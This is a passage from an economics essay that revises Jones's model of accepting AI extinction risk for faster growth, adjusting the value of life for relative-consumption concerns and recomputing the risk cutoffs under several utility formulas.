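This changes Jones's rule as follows. Workers who choose between jobs risk dying alone, so the ratio estimated from their wages is v = L/(U₁·c), where U₁ is again the extra welfare from a dollar that nobody else gets. In Jones's model everyone dies together, so one more year of running the AI has an expected cost of δ·(1−β)·L per person. The benefit is still g·c·(1−α)·U₁, so the rule becomes

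δ × v(1−β)/(1−α) ≤ g.

The corrected value of a year of life is therefore v(1−β)/(1−α) (own derivation). When β = 0, this equals v/(1−α), as in the previous section. When β = α, the two corrections cancel, and the planner uses Jones's original v.

The table uses v = 6 and α = 0.5. Its last two columns also assume logarithmic utility, 10% growth and a 1% yearly extinction risk. With these assumptions, the formula for consumption at the stopping point is log c* = 10 − 6(1−β)/(1−α) (own arithmetic).

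| Comparative share of survival, β | Corrected value of a year of life | Highest acceptable yearly risk for 10% growth | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.83% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 9.6 | 1.04% | 4 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.67% | 40 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 3.6 | 2.78% | 64 | 47% |

At β = 0.2, survival loses a fifth of its value but growth loses half, so the society still accepts less risk than Jones calculated. At β = 0.7, survival loses more of its value than growth does, and the society accepts an almost even chance of extinction. Status concerns therefore make a planner more willing to gamble only if β is larger than α.

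β need not be close to α, even though both come from comparing oneself with others, because α describes one extra dollar while β describes everything a person loses by dying. A man might buy his car mainly to impress the neighbours and still want to live mainly for other reasons.

One way to quantify β is to treat the dead as people who consume nothing while the living consume the average, c̄. Suppose each dollar above the average adds k to a person's welfare and each dollar below it subtracts k. A woman with average consumption has a status of zero. If only she dies, her status falls to −k·c̄. If everyone dies, there is no average to fall below, so her status stays at zero. The comparative part of her loss when only she dies is therefore k·c̄.

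An extra dollar gives her k in standing, which by the definition of α equals α·U₁. Since she consumes the average, the comparative part of her loss is α·U₁·c. Her whole loss from dying alone is v·U₁·c. Dividing the comparative part by the whole gives

β = α/v.

With α = 0.5 and v = 6, β is only 0.083, and the corrected value of a year of life is 11 instead of 12 (own derivation). Under this assumption, survival loses some value, but far less than growth does. Comparison with others accounts for half the benefit of an extra dollar but only a twelfth of the loss from dying, because a year of life is worth much more than a year's consumption.

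Being dead while others live might be worse than having the lowest income. For β to reach 0.5, it would have to be six times as bad as this calculation assumes, equivalent to losing three years' consumption for every year of life lost instead of half a year's. VSLs can't show whether it is that bad, because they are based only on deaths that leave other people alive. Researchers would have to ask people directly how they compare dying while others live with dying when others die too.

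A more basic objection is that the dead can't envy anyone. Jones gives death a value of zero, whoever else is alive. A defender of the argument could reply that people care about some things they will never experience, and that a worker's dread of missing out affects the wage he demands while he is alive. That is fair, but it applies equally to people's hopes for what will happen after they die, and most people hope that others will live on.

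### If the whole value of life were relative

The most extreme claim is that people value life only for how well they do compared with others. Both α and β would then equal 1, and the corrected value of a year of life would be 0/0, which is undefined. Growth for everyone would be worth nothing, and so would everyone's survival. So even if the claim were true, a planner would have no reason to accept extinction risk for the sake of growth.

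The claim is also false in its simplest form. If welfare were just k × (c − c̄) and death counted as zero, a person with average consumption would be indifferent between living and dying. Anyone below the average would be better off dead and would pay nothing to be safer, so their VSL would be zero or less.

The best evidence against this comes from people who are poor compared with their neighbours. Redfern, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods*, surveyed 1,820 people in Ghana and Kenya whose consumption averaged $329 per person. Community leaders ranked households by wealth, and the researchers then used a poverty index to check which were poor. After some training in probability, respondents said how much they would pay, in instalments over ten years, to reduce the risk of death for themselves and their children. Their answers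 gave VSLs of $66,795 to $90,453, adjusted for local prices.

People are unlikely to give a negative answer when asked about their willingness to pay, so the survey couldn't easily have shown that they thought their lives worse than death. It could have produced values near zero, but it didn't. Redfern and colleagues also asked the same people to choose, as if deciding for their community, between programmes that save lives and programmes that give out cash. The results were similar, although respondents put much more weight on saving young children. This suggests the positive values don't depend on how people deal with very small probabilities or on what they can personally afford.

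People's behaviour can suggest much lower values than surveys do. León and Miguel (2016), in *Risky Transportation Choices and the Value of a Statistical Life*, cite a study in which rural Kenyans' willingness to walk further for cleaner water implied a value of less than $1,000 for preventing one child's death from diarrhoea. This is far below the survey figures, though still above zero, and it is a value for children's lives rather than the parents' own. Households may also have lacked information about what makes water safe.

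León and Miguel studied 561 travellers who had to cross an estuary between Sierra Leone's capital and its airport. They could take a ferry, water taxi, hovercraft or helicopter, which differed in price, speed and accident record. The helicopter was the fastest but had about 18 deaths per 100,000 passenger trips, compared with fewer than 3 for the water taxi. The choices of African travellers implied an average VSL of $577,000, and those of other travellers $924,000. This is weaker evidence against the relative view, because the Africans in the sample were middle-class or wealthy, and were poor only if they compared themselves with the foreigners travelling beside them.

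In the United States, Kniesner and colleagues estimated the VSL of men at the 10th percentile of wages, who earned $8.66 an hour, at about $3.5 million. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero on its own, because a 95% range calculated from its standard error runs from slightly below zero to $7.5 million (own arithmetic).

Kniesner and colleagues found that VSLs fall faster than income among low earners. At the 10th percentile, a family income 1% lower goes with a VSL 2.24% lower. The straight line they fitted would reach zero at a family income of about $21,200 (own arithmetic), but this is little evidence for the relative view because the lowest income to which they fitted it was about $33,600. The steep fall can also be explained without status. Jones's model contains no comparisons with other people, yet with a curvature of 2, the VSL of a person with average consumption falls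 by 2.2% when their consumption falls by 1% (own arithmetic).

A defender of the relative view could rank the dead below all the living. A single person's death would then lower their status from k × (c − c̄) to −k·c̄, a loss of k·c. This loss is positive for rich and poor alike, so positive VSLs among the poor would no longer count against the view. But an extra dollar is worth k, so v would be 1 at every income, and a worker with 40 years to live would have a VSL of only 40 years' consumption.

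The American figures are much higher. At the median wage, $7.6 million is 220 years of full-time pay, and even at the 10th percentile the central estimate is 200 years (own arithmetic). The only remaining way to avoid the conclusion is to suppose that being dead while others live is far worse than the gap in consumption suggests. These studies provide no evidence for that, though no VSL could rule it out.

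### What extinction destroys beyond individual lives

A person's loss may also be greater when everyone else dies. Jones acknowledges the instinct that a 10% chance of extinction may call for more caution than the certain death of 10% of the population.

The missing-out argument implies the opposite. Suppose a person who dies alone loses 100 units and β is 0.5. If 10% of the population is certain to die, each person's expected loss is 10 units. With a 10% chance that everyone dies, it is only 5. People who cared only about their own loss should therefore prefer the risk of extinction. The instinct that Jones describes suggests that many people consider extinction worse than the same risk spread over separate deaths. It doesn't prove that β is zero, since they may be thinking about humanity's future and not about themselves.

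The philosopher Samuel Scheffler devised a thought experiment that isolates this. As the New Statesman describes it, you learn that an asteroid will hit Earth 30 days after your death and kill everyone. The asteroid wouldn't shorten your life, and if you were mainly afraid of missing out, the news might even be a relief, because nobody would outlive you by more than a month. Scheffler assumes that people would instead be troubled. The New Statesman agrees and concludes that we care about things beyond our own experience.

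Scheffler argues more generally that much of what people value depends on others living after them. Someone who is working on a cure that will take 50 years to develop, or who wants to pass on a language, needs other people to survive for the work to have a point. For such a person, dying along with everyone else is worse than dying alone, which makes β negative. This effect and the effect of comparison can both apply to the same person. If the end of comparison reduces the loss by 20%, and the failure of everything the person hoped would continue increases it by 30%, β is −0.1. With v = 6 and α = 0.5, the corrected value of a year of life is then 13.2, more than if β were zero (own arithmetic).

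We can't use the asteroid case to estimate how large this effect is, because Scheffler assumes the reaction and doesn't measure it. He also imagines people who know what is coming, whereas a sudden catastrophe might give no warning and cause no despair beforehand, though it would still end whatever people hoped would outlast them.

Extinction also prevents future people from ever living, which can change the decision in Jones's second model. In that model, AI brings a one-time risk of extinction and then, in the most extreme case, immediate infinite consumption. Without AI, consumption would grow by 2% a year. Jones gives later generations more weight by reducing the effective discount rate from 2% to 0.55%. The highest one-time risk worth taking then falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with a curvature of 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with a curvature of 3. If the planner doesn't discount the future at all,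 no risk is worth taking.

These figures assume that AI doesn't also lengthen life. The cutoffs fall because utility has a ceiling at these curvatures, and ordinary growth would eventually bring later generations close to it. A patient planner would therefore be risking an enormous future to reach that ceiling somewhat sooner.

Part of what troubles people about the asteroid in Scheffler's argument may be that future lives won't happen. A planner who counts the value of those lives directly and then adds this concern would count some of the same loss twice.

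Philosophers disagree about whether the absence of future people is a loss. Truthdig distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Almost everyone agrees that the process would be very bad if it involved mass suffering, but there are many views about the state. Roger Crisp asks whether someone who could prevent sudden extinction by deflecting an asteroid should do so. The answer would clearly be yes if extinction were bad for all sentient beings, but he denies that it would be. Continued existence will also bring a huge amount of suffering to humans and to the other sentient beings who vastly outnumber them, and he thinks we have to weigh this against the interests of those who would have good lives. If the suffering were great enough, the loss from extinction would be smaller than the value of the human lives it ended, but this would have nothing to do with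 relative consumption.

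## The case for making no adjustment

Both arguments so far replace v, the ratio that Jones takes from wage evidence, with v(1−β)/(1−α). Some economists think that governments should keep using v. Thomas Kniesner and Kip Viscusi, who has led much of the research on VSLs, replied to Frank and Sunstein soon after their article came out. Their reply, *A Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2002), appeared in a law journal the next year as *Why Relative Economic Position Does Not Matter*. It concluded that regulators should leave their evaluations unchanged. Kniesner and Viscusi saw no reason to believe that relative position matters to people's decisions in general or to agencies' calculations.

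They had ordinary regulation in mind, and some of the case doesn't carry over to extinction. A working-paper summary with much the same wording, listed on EconPapers under Crocker and Moran (2002), *Economic Position Does Not Matter*, adds that almost doubling the VSL would hardly change which of a broad set of regulations are worth having. But in Jones's problem, at a yearly risk of 1%, doubling v from 6 to 12 takes the society from 40 years of AI to none.

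The same summary points out that agencies often use a range of values, and that Frank and Sunstein's figure falls below the top of it. Today the corrected figure stays within the health department's range only if α is no higher than about 0.34, because the top of the 2026 range, $21.5 million, is 1.52 times the central estimate. At the survey average of 0.5, the corrected figure would be $28.2 million (own arithmetic). An agency that used the whole range to correct for status would also have no room to allow for errors in the estimate itself.

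### Whom people compare themselves with, and on what

*Three Questions About the Economics of Relative Position*, another response to Frank and Sunstein, argues that we can't tell from theory alone whether status concerns raise or lower the value of safety. The answer depends on which group people compare themselves with, which characteristics of the group they care about, and how strongly. Frank and Sunstein assume that people like others to become worse off, and that they compare incomes more than they compare health and safety. Different assumptions can lead to the opposite conclusion.

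Choosing the comparison group is a serious problem in measuring the effect. According to Crocker and Moran's summary, no statistical model reveals whom a person compares himself with. A researcher has to pick a group in advance and then remove its influence, and may pick the wrong one. Surveys haven't identified a typical group either, and most econometric studies find effects that are small or impossible to separate from other influences.

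The choice of reference group matters less for growth that reaches everyone, though, than it does for regulation. A safety rule may cover a worker's colleagues but not his neighbours, whereas in Jones's model colleagues, neighbours and strangers all get richer at the same rate. The choice still affects how we should read the wage evidence. It would also matter if people compared themselves only with their own past, because other people's growth would then take nothing away from anyone, and α would be zero. Kniesner (2019), in *Behavioral Economics and the Value of a Statistical Life*, suggests that a person may be his or her own reference group for consumption.

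Frank and Sunstein concede that concern for relative safety could cancel their correction, and Crocker and Moran's summary suggests that such offsetting may be why researchers find so little. Frank (2005), a paper on consumption and lifestyles, likewise traces the loss of welfare to people comparing themselves more keenly in some domains than in others. Frank doesn't think safety is one of the keener domains. Writing to the economist David Friedman, in *Robert Frank's Reply to My Reply to ...*, he called the demand for health and safety one of the least positional of all demands. Surveys can test this for jobs and products, but even a strong concern for relative safety wouldn't show that survival loses value in an extinction, because a miner who resents being the only one without a helmet may still find no comfort in the thought of everyone dying together.

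### Altruism

*Three Questions* also objects to how strongly Frank and Sunstein assume people compare themselves with others. Their estimate for research chemists implies that people would be willing to spend $6,000 of a $10,000 raise to prevent their coworkers from getting the same raise. The paper replies that some people might pay to hold down a colleague's salary, but others would surely pay to increase it. It says Frank and Sunstein ignore altruism completely, and cites direct evidence that only a minority of people act as the two assume.

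Altruism can make α negative. Suppose each dollar Ben gets is worth 20 cents to Anna. A raise for both is then worth 1.2 times as much to her as a raise for her alone, so α is −0.2. If β is zero, the planner's value of a year of life falls from 6 to 5. Under logarithmic utility, with Jones's growth and risk, the society would run the AI for 50 years instead of 40 and accept a 39% risk of extinction instead of 33% (own arithmetic).

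But if Anna is glad about Ben's raise, she is presumably also glad that he is alive. Suppose she gives his whole welfare 20% of the weight she gives her own, and wants him to do well whether or not she is alive. Growth for both is still worth 1.2 times growth for her alone. Extinction is now 1.2 times as bad for her as her own death alone, because she loses her own life and also the value she places on his. So β is −0.2 as well, the two effects cancel, and the planner is back at 6 (own derivation). Altruism makes a society more willing to gamble only if people care more about each other's spending than about each other's lives, which would be odd.

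The case for making no adjustment also gains little from the fact that only a minority care about status. When everyone's consumption rises together, a planner adds up the gains, so the average α determines the total. If 40% of people have an α of 0.5 and everyone else has an α of zero, the average is 0.2. With β at zero, that average cuts Jones's 40 years to 25 (own arithmetic).

*Three Questions* concludes that economists will probably build status into policy analysis eventually, but that doing so now is premature. It argues that people's preferences vary too much, and the evidence is too limited, to tell whether the policies Frank and Sunstein suggest would make people better or worse off. This is the most reasonable version of the case for making no adjustment. Its weakness is that the unadjusted number is also a guess, which is right only if α and β are both zero or happen to be equal.

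Suppose a planner thinks that α is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5 and that β is zero. A dollar for everyone is then worth either 100% or 50% of what a dollar is worth to someone who gets it alone, or 75% on average. The planner should therefore use a v of 6/0.75, or 8, in which case the society runs the AI for 20 years and accepts an 18% risk (own arithmetic). Uncertainty about β lowers v if positive values are more likely than negative ones. Uncertainty about both numbers supports keeping the original v only if the planner's average guess is the same for both.

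### Adding rank to the wage equation

Kniesner and Viscusi (2005), in *Value of a Statistical Life*, also looked for an effect of status in the labour market. They said past work had relied on hypothetical examples, and they wanted a test based on what workers actually do. They matched wages from the Current Population Survey, a large American household survey, to fatality risks that they constructed from Bureau of Labor Statistics data for each industry and occupation group.

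Economists usually estimate the VSL by regressing the logarithm of workers' wages on their risk of death on the job and on personal characteristics, which *Risk without reward* (2023) lists as age, education, experience, marital status and gender. The coefficient on risk measures how much wages rise with risk among otherwise similar workers. If workers on $60,000 earn 2% more, or $1,200, for each extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death, their VSL is $1,200 × 10,000, or $12 million.

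This equation has no term for status. Kniesner describes the hypothesis that this omission makes the estimated VSL too low. If it does, adding relative position should raise the estimate. Kniesner and Viscusi measured relative position in two ways, as a worker's wage rank in their state and as their wage rank among people of the same gender in that state. Including relative position lowered the estimated VSL by 25% to 33%, which they describe as the opposite of what relative-position theorists had hypothesised.

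Applying a fall of that size to Jones's number would reduce v from 6 to between 4 and 4.5. The highest acceptable yearly risk for 10% growth would rise from 1.67% to between 2.2% and 2.5%. With logarithmic utility and a yearly risk of 1%, the society would run the AI for 55 to 60 years and accept a total risk of 42% to 45% (own arithmetic). So the result, if it measured what it seems to measure, would more than cancel Frank and Sunstein's argument.

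There are two reasons to doubt that it does. First, a worker's wage rank is calculated from the same wage that the equation is meant to explain. An equation that includes rank compares the wages of workers in dangerous jobs with those of other workers of the same rank. These wages can't differ much, because a worker who earned much more would rank higher.

A simple case shows what happens. Let the log wage equal b × risk plus everything else that affects pay, and let rank follow the log wage apart from some random noise. Adding rank to the equation then changes the coefficient on risk from b to

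b × (1 − κ),

where κ (kappa) is the share of the variation in rank, among workers facing the same risk, that comes from pay and not from noise (own derivation). The estimated VSL falls by that share even if no worker has ever given a thought to rank. How far it falls in real data depends on the exact equation, so this doesn't prove that the whole 25% to 33% is an artefact. But we should expect some fall either way, and the one Kniesner and Viscusi found is therefore weak evidence against status effects.

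A perfect measure of rank would not solve the other problem. Wage equations measure a private trade between pay and safety. Frank and Sunstein explicitly assume that the equations measure it well, but object to how agencies use the result.

A study of wages and job risks in a single year could not settle the matter. Imagine two countries, Northland and Southland, in which average consumption, c̄, is 1. Northlanders don't care about status, and their welfare is 6 + log c. Southlanders do, and their welfare is 10 + log c + (2/3) × log(c/c̄), which gives an α of 0.4. For a Northlander who consumes c, the value of a year of life is 6 + log c. A Southlander's welfare at c̄ = 1 is 10 + (5/3) × log c, and a small percentage rise in his own consumption adds 5/3 times as much welfare as it would in Northland. Dividing his welfare by 5/3 gives 6 + log c again, so the study would find the same value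 of a year of life in both countries at any given c.

Southlanders therefore accept the same trades between pay and risk as Northlanders at every income, so no wage equation could be used to tell the two countries apart, whether or not it includes rank. But if a person loses as much by dying along with everyone else as by dying alone, a planner comparing growth for all with survival for all should use a v of 6 in Northland and 10 in Southland (own derivation).

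Kniesner and Viscusi's paper doesn't reject all comparisons, either. Accounting for workers' life-cycle position relative to others raised the paper's VSL estimates by up to 20%, especially for older workers. Kniesner later named reference groups, defined by several attributes at once, as one of the two best links between behavioural economics and VSL research.

He remains sceptical about income, because he thinks an extra $1,000 from an unglamorous, dangerous job that may also injure you is unlikely to bring much social status. But neighbours may notice a new car more than the job that paid for it. If people do look down on dangerous work, there is a different error, because part of the extra pay compensates for low prestige rather than the risk of death. If a worker gets $1,400 for a 1-in-10,000 risk and $280 of it compensates for prestige, his VSL is $11.2 million, not $14 million (own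 arithmetic). Researchers could deal with this by comparing jobs of similar prestige, which is not the same as comparing workers with similar wages.

Some critics deny that wages reward risk. A newspaper explained the VSL by supposing that lumberjacks get an extra $1,000 a year for a job that kills one in 1,000 of them. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, says the story is probably invented. Its author says the economist Peter Dorman has convinced him that there is no evidence that workers demand higher wages to take jobs with a greater risk of death. If Dorman is right, the unadjusted number has no better support than the adjusted one. Jones would have to estimate v from other evidence, such as surveys or people's choices between means of transport, and most of that evidence also concerns what one person would pay alone.

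### How the value of life rises with income

If Northland and Southland both became richer, the value of a year of life for an average person would rise more slowly in Southland. In Northland, it would still be 6 + log c. In Southland, log(c/c̄) stays at zero for an average person however rich the country gets, so welfare is 10 + log c, and dividing by 5/3 gives 6 + 0.6 × log c.

This suggests a test. The income elasticity of the VSL is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. Income here means consumption, and the VSL is proportional to v × c, so the elasticity equals 1 plus the percentage rise in v. When one person's consumption goes up by 1%, v goes up by 0.01, which is 1/v percent of v. When everyone's goes up by 1%, v rises by only (1−α) times as much. With logarithmic utility, the elasticities are therefore

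- between people at one date: 1 + 1/v
- for a whole society over time: 1 + (1−α)/v

(own derivation). If v is 6 and α is 0.5, they are 1.17 and 1.08. So if people care about relative consumption, the VSL should rise faster with income when we compare rich and poor people than when we compare rich and poor periods. If they don't, the two rates should be the same.

The best-known historical estimate is above both figures. Costa and Kahn (2004), in *Changes in the Value of Life*, estimated the VSL in the United States for every tenth year from 1940 to 1980 and found an elasticity of 1.5 to 1.7 with respect to output per person. American agencies typically assume a far lower elasticity of 0.4 to 0.6, according to Hammitt and Robinson (2011) in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*.

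Estimates from a single period vary just as much. Some run from about two thirds to one, while Kniesner and colleagues' figure for American men at the 10th percentile of wages was 2.24. Compared with Costa and Kahn's range, the lower estimates suggest that the VSL rises faster over time than between people, while the figure of 2.24 suggests that it rises more slowly over time, as it should if people care about status. Neither comparison is persuasive, because the predicted gap is only α/v. At a v of 6 it can't exceed 0.17 even if α is 1, and the estimates differ by several times that amount.

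Many other things could produce such differences. Costa and Kahn note that fatal accident rates fell at an unprecedented pace between 1940 and 1980, and the workers who still held dangerous jobs in 1980 may have differed from those who held them in 1940. People could also expect to live longer by 1980, so they lost more years by dying early. In comparisons between people, a worker's income in one year is a poor guide to his lifetime consumption, which tends to make the measured elasticity too low. Costa and Kahn used output per person, which is not the same as consumption.

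Curvature, γ, can also explain a high elasticity. In Jones's model, which leaves out concern for status, the elasticity is γ + 1/v. If v is 6, Costa and Kahn's range implies a γ of about 1.3 to 1.5 (own arithmetic). An economist who chose γ to fit the historical record would get a good fit whether or not people cared about status.

The historical elasticity still matters for Jones's problem. If the VSL kept rising 1.5% to 1.7% for each 1% of growth, the AI would raise v from 6 to 10 in 7 to 10 years instead of 40, and the society would accept a total risk of 7% to 10%. With the agencies' elasticity of 0.4 to 0.6, the VSL would rise more slowly than consumption, so v would fall as people got richer. A society that started using the AI would then have no reason to stop while that pattern lasted (own arithmetic). Agencies chose their figure for modest growth over a few decades, and it makes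 little sense for a world where consumption multiplies many times over.

### Whether envy should count

Aronsson and colleagues describe a paternalist government that gives no weight to people's concern for relative standing. They call this "laundering" people's preferences. They name Amartya Sen, John Harsanyi and Robert Goodin among those who have argued against counting envy in social welfare, and Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez among those more willing to count it. Harsanyi wanted social welfare to rest on people's true preferences, not those distorted by ignorance, careless thinking or strong emotion. He also wanted to exclude clearly antisocial attitudes.

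Public opinion gives this view some support. Aronsson and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by Matthew Weinzierl, in which Americans were sceptical of redistribution based on envy, even when it would directly increase welfare.

Frank and Sunstein reply that they have more than envy in mind. People can't avoid judging many goods against a standard that their society sets. When the standard rises, things that used to satisfy them no longer do. Someone can come to find a flat cramped because most homes have become larger, without resenting the people who live in them. A planner who wants to know how much people will enjoy larger homes needs to take this into account, whatever he thinks of envy.

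Rank can also help people get things they want for other reasons. In *Robert Frank's Reply*, an earlier letter to Friedman, Frank says that high social rank has substantial instrumental value. Suppose that ten houses in a town have a view of the sea. The ten highest bidders get them, so doubling everyone's income only raises the price. Even a government that ignored envy would conclude that the extra money spent on those houses had bought nothing. So some of α may remain after preferences are laundered.

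Frank goes further in *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, where he applies John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. He argues that people who move ahead of others often do harm that meets this test, because it includes large and tangible economic losses as well as bad feelings. *Assume the Positional*, a comment on Frank's work, grants that positional goods are scarce but says that various mechanisms reduce the waste and that Frank overstates the case for a government solution. That dispute is about whether the state should tax or restrict what people buy. A planner who weighs growth against extinction has to put a value on growth whichever side is right.

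A planner who ignores status completely still can't use the VSL from wages without correcting it, because the workers who produced it did care about status. Suppose a worker with an α of 0.5 would give up at most $1,400 a year to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, which implies a VSL of $14 million. Half of what he would lose is the use of the money, and the other half is standing. A planner who counts only the use of the money values each dollar half as much as the worker does, so the same safety is worth $2,800 to him and the VSL is $28 million (own arithmetic). If he kept the $14 million, the worker's concern for status would reduce the value placed on the worker's survival.

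If part of the loss from dying is doing worse than the survivors, a planner who disregards status leaves that part out too, and the corrected value of a year of life is again v(1−β)/(1−α) (own derivation). A planner who respects status gets the same result because neither growth for everyone nor extinction changes anyone's standing relative to others.

The two planners can disagree when falling behind hurts more than getting ahead pleases, because growth then increases the total harm from comparison. A planner who respects status preferences counts that harm against growth, so a planner who ignores them values growth slightly more and accepts slightly more risk.

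Someone could still defend the uncorrected VSL by arguing that a government should value risk at the price workers themselves accept. But in Frank and Sunstein's example, Smith and Jones each turn down the safe job, even though both would vote for a rule that gave it to both of them.

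## How the comparison enters utility, and why it matters for very large gains

Dividing v by 1−α adjusts for status when a society weighs survival against a small amount of extra growth, but it doesn't determine the value of a hundredfold increase in everyone's consumption. The benefit of each further increase falls as people get richer, and status concerns can make it fall faster or more slowly. AI scenarios that might justify a serious risk of extinction involve very large increases, and two utility formulas with the same α today can imply opposite conclusions about whether the risk is worth taking.

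### Jones's second model

In Jones's second model, society chooses once whether to adopt AI. With AI, everyone dies at once with probability δ, and otherwise consumption grows at 10% a year forever or becomes infinite immediately. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year. The risk cutoff is the δ at which both options have the same expected welfare.

Jones adds up the utility of everyone alive in each year and discounts the future. His effective discount rate is 2% a year: 1% for impatience, after subtracting the birth rate, and 1% for deaths. A year of life is again worth six years of consumption today. With a curvature of 2, utility is then 7 − 1/c, where c = 1 now. The constant 7, received every year for ever and discounted at 2%, is worth 7/0.02 = 350. The term 1/c shrinks at the growth rate g, so its discounted total is 1/(0.02 + g). Leaving out the size of the population, which cancels,

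welfare = 350 − 1/(0.02 + g).

Without AI, g is 2% and welfare is 350 − 25 = 325. With 10% growth, welfare is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7, and with infinite consumption it is 350. Society should accept 10% growth if (1 − δ) × 341.7 is at least 325, which gives a cutoff of 4.9% for δ. For infinite consumption, the cutoff is 7.1%. The cutoffs are close because 10% growth provides two thirds of the welfare gain from infinite consumption. Both cutoffs assume that AI doesn't lengthen life.

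### Three formulas for relative consumption

Economists have several ways to put average consumption, c̄, into a person's utility:

- **Difference form:** ū + (c − αc̄)^(1−γ) / (1−γ). People subtract a fraction of average consumption from their own, as Anna and Ben did.
- **Ratio form:** ū + (c/c̄^α)^(1−γ) / (1−γ). People divide their own consumption by a power of the average.
- **Separate status term:** ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ) + k × log(c/c̄). Consumption has its usual value, and standing adds or subtracts something on top.

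Johansson-Stenman and Sterner give a version of each formula. *Asset Prices under Habit Formation and Catching Up with the Joneses* (Abel 1990) is a well-known source for the ratio form. In it, utility depends on a person's consumption relative to the average in an earlier period. The delay makes little difference here, since a one-year lag would only raise the 5.7% cutoff calculated below for the ratio form to 5.8% (own arithmetic).

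Hopkins gives status its own place in the utility function, next to visible and other consumption. The simplest way to do that is to add status as a separate term. This term has to be zero when everyone consumes the same amount, or it can produce strange results for large increases in consumption. In one example, Johansson-Stenman and Sterner subtract a fixed amount of utility for every unit that other people consume. If γ is 2 and α is 0.5 today, this formula implies that further growth makes everybody worse off once consumption has risen by 41% (own arithmetic). The formula may be harmless for studying small projects, but it can't describe very large gains.

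### Recalculating the cutoffs

Each formula must match the wage evidence before we can compare it with Jones's. Here is the full calculation for the ratio form with γ = 2 and α = 0.5 (own derivation).

A person's utility is ū − √c̄/c. At c = c̄ = 1, a small increase in a person's own consumption raises their utility by 1 per unit, and the same increase for everyone else lowers it by 0.5 per unit, so α is 0.5, as required. For v to be 6, today's utility must be 6, so ū must be 7.

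When everyone consumes c, √c̄/c becomes 1/√c, and each person's utility is

7 − 1/√c.

The term 1/√c shrinks at only half the growth rate, so

welfare = 350 − 1/(0.02 + g/2).

This is 350 − 33.3 = 316.7 without AI, 350 − 14.3 = 335.7 with 10% growth, and 350 with infinite consumption. The cutoffs are 1 − 316.7/335.7 = 5.7% for 10% growth and 1 − 316.7/350 = 9.5% for infinite consumption.

The same steps give the rest of this table (own arithmetic, except that Jones reports the cutoffs in the first row):

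| Formula, with γ = 2 and α = 0.5 | Utility when everyone consumes c | Cutoff for 10% growth | Cutoff for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparison | 7 − 1/c | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| Difference form | 26 − 2/c | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| Separate status term | 13 − 1/c | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| Ratio form | 7 − 1/√c | 5.7% | 9.5% |

The difference form and the separate term give identical cutoffs because 26 − 2/c is twice 13 − 1/c, and rescaling utility doesn't change the cutoffs. In both, a planner's value of a year of life is 12 instead of 6, and the cutoffs fall by nearly half. The ratio form also raises the planner's value of a year of life to 12, but its cutoffs are higher than Jones's.

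The pattern is the same at a curvature of 3, where Jones's cutoffs are 1.9% and 2.6%. The difference form lowers them to 1.0% and 1.3%, and the ratio form raises them to 2.6% and 3.8% (own arithmetic).

### Why the ratio form raises the cutoff

In Jones's model with γ = 2, today's utility is 6 and its ceiling is 7, so higher consumption can never add more than 1 unit a year. The ratio form has the same starting point and ceiling. Status makes the next 1% of growth worth half as much, but growth can eventually add the same total, although consumption must rise much further to approach it.

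Ordinary growth therefore takes longer to deliver the gain in the ratio form. At 2% growth a year, the gap between utility and its ceiling halves every 69 years, compared with every 35 years in Jones's model. The welfare that people miss by getting rich slowly is worth 33.3 in the ratio form and 25 in Jones's model. Infinite consumption removes the gap at once, so the gain from AI is larger in the ratio form, where ordinary growth closes the gap more slowly.

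The reversal disappears without ordinary growth. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever, the cutoff for 10% growth is 12.2% in Jones's model and 10.6% in the ratio form, and the cutoff for infinite consumption is 14.3% in both (own arithmetic).

The effect on the cutoff also depends on the discount rate. A planner who discounts the future heavily cares mostly about the early years of the boom, when status concerns still make growth worth less. At an effective discount rate of 5%, the ratio form lowers the cutoff for 10% growth from 5.7% to 5.1%. At rates below about 3.4%, it raises the cutoff. For infinite consumption, it raises the cutoff at any positive discount rate (own arithmetic).

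Very strong status concerns also undo the reversal for 10% growth. Once α passes about 0.83, growth at that rate moves people towards the ceiling so slowly that the cutoff falls below Jones's 4.9%, and it approaches zero as α approaches 1. The cutoff for infinite consumption instead keeps rising, towards 14.3%, because infinity raised to any positive power is still infinity. A planner who thinks that doubling everyone's consumption is nearly worthless would still accept a one-in-seven risk of extinction to make consumption infinite (own arithmetic). This odd result is a reason to trust the figures for 10% growth more than those for infinite consumption.

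Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so there is no maximum that AI would only help people reach sooner, and an α of 0.5 halves the value of every doubling of consumption. Welfare in Jones's model is then v/0.02 + g/0.02². With v = 6, welfare is 350 without AI and 550 with 10% growth, which gives a cutoff of 36%. Jones reports 35% for a curvature of 1.01. With status, the planner's v doubles to 12, the totals become 650 and 850, and the cutoff falls to 24%. All three formulas give this cutoff when γ is 1 (own arithmetic). If AI made consumption infinite, any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable with or without status, a result Jones finds unappealing.

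In the ratio form, status lowers the cutoff for 10% growth when the curvature γ is between 1 and about 1.55, and raises it when γ is higher. At γ = 1.5, status lowers the cutoff only from 10.3% to 10.0% (own arithmetic).

These calculations set β, the comparative share of survival, to zero. If β equalled α, the two corrections would cancel for a small amount of growth, but in the ratio form they wouldn't cancel for a large amount. With α and β both at 0.5, the cutoffs would be 10.3% and 16.7%, about twice Jones's (own arithmetic).

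### One person's curvature and everyone's

The ratio form stands out because its γ of 2 measures curvature for one person, not for society. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner distinguish individual curvature from social curvature. Individual curvature is how fast the benefit of extra consumption falls when one person gets richer and others stay where they are. Social curvature, which would apply to a risky choice made on behalf of the whole population, is how fast that benefit falls when everybody gets richer together.

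In the ratio form, c/√c̄ rises by 1% when one person consumes 1% more, but by only 0.5% when everyone does. Utility is therefore less curved when everyone's consumption rises together, so an individual curvature of 2 becomes a social curvature of 1.5.

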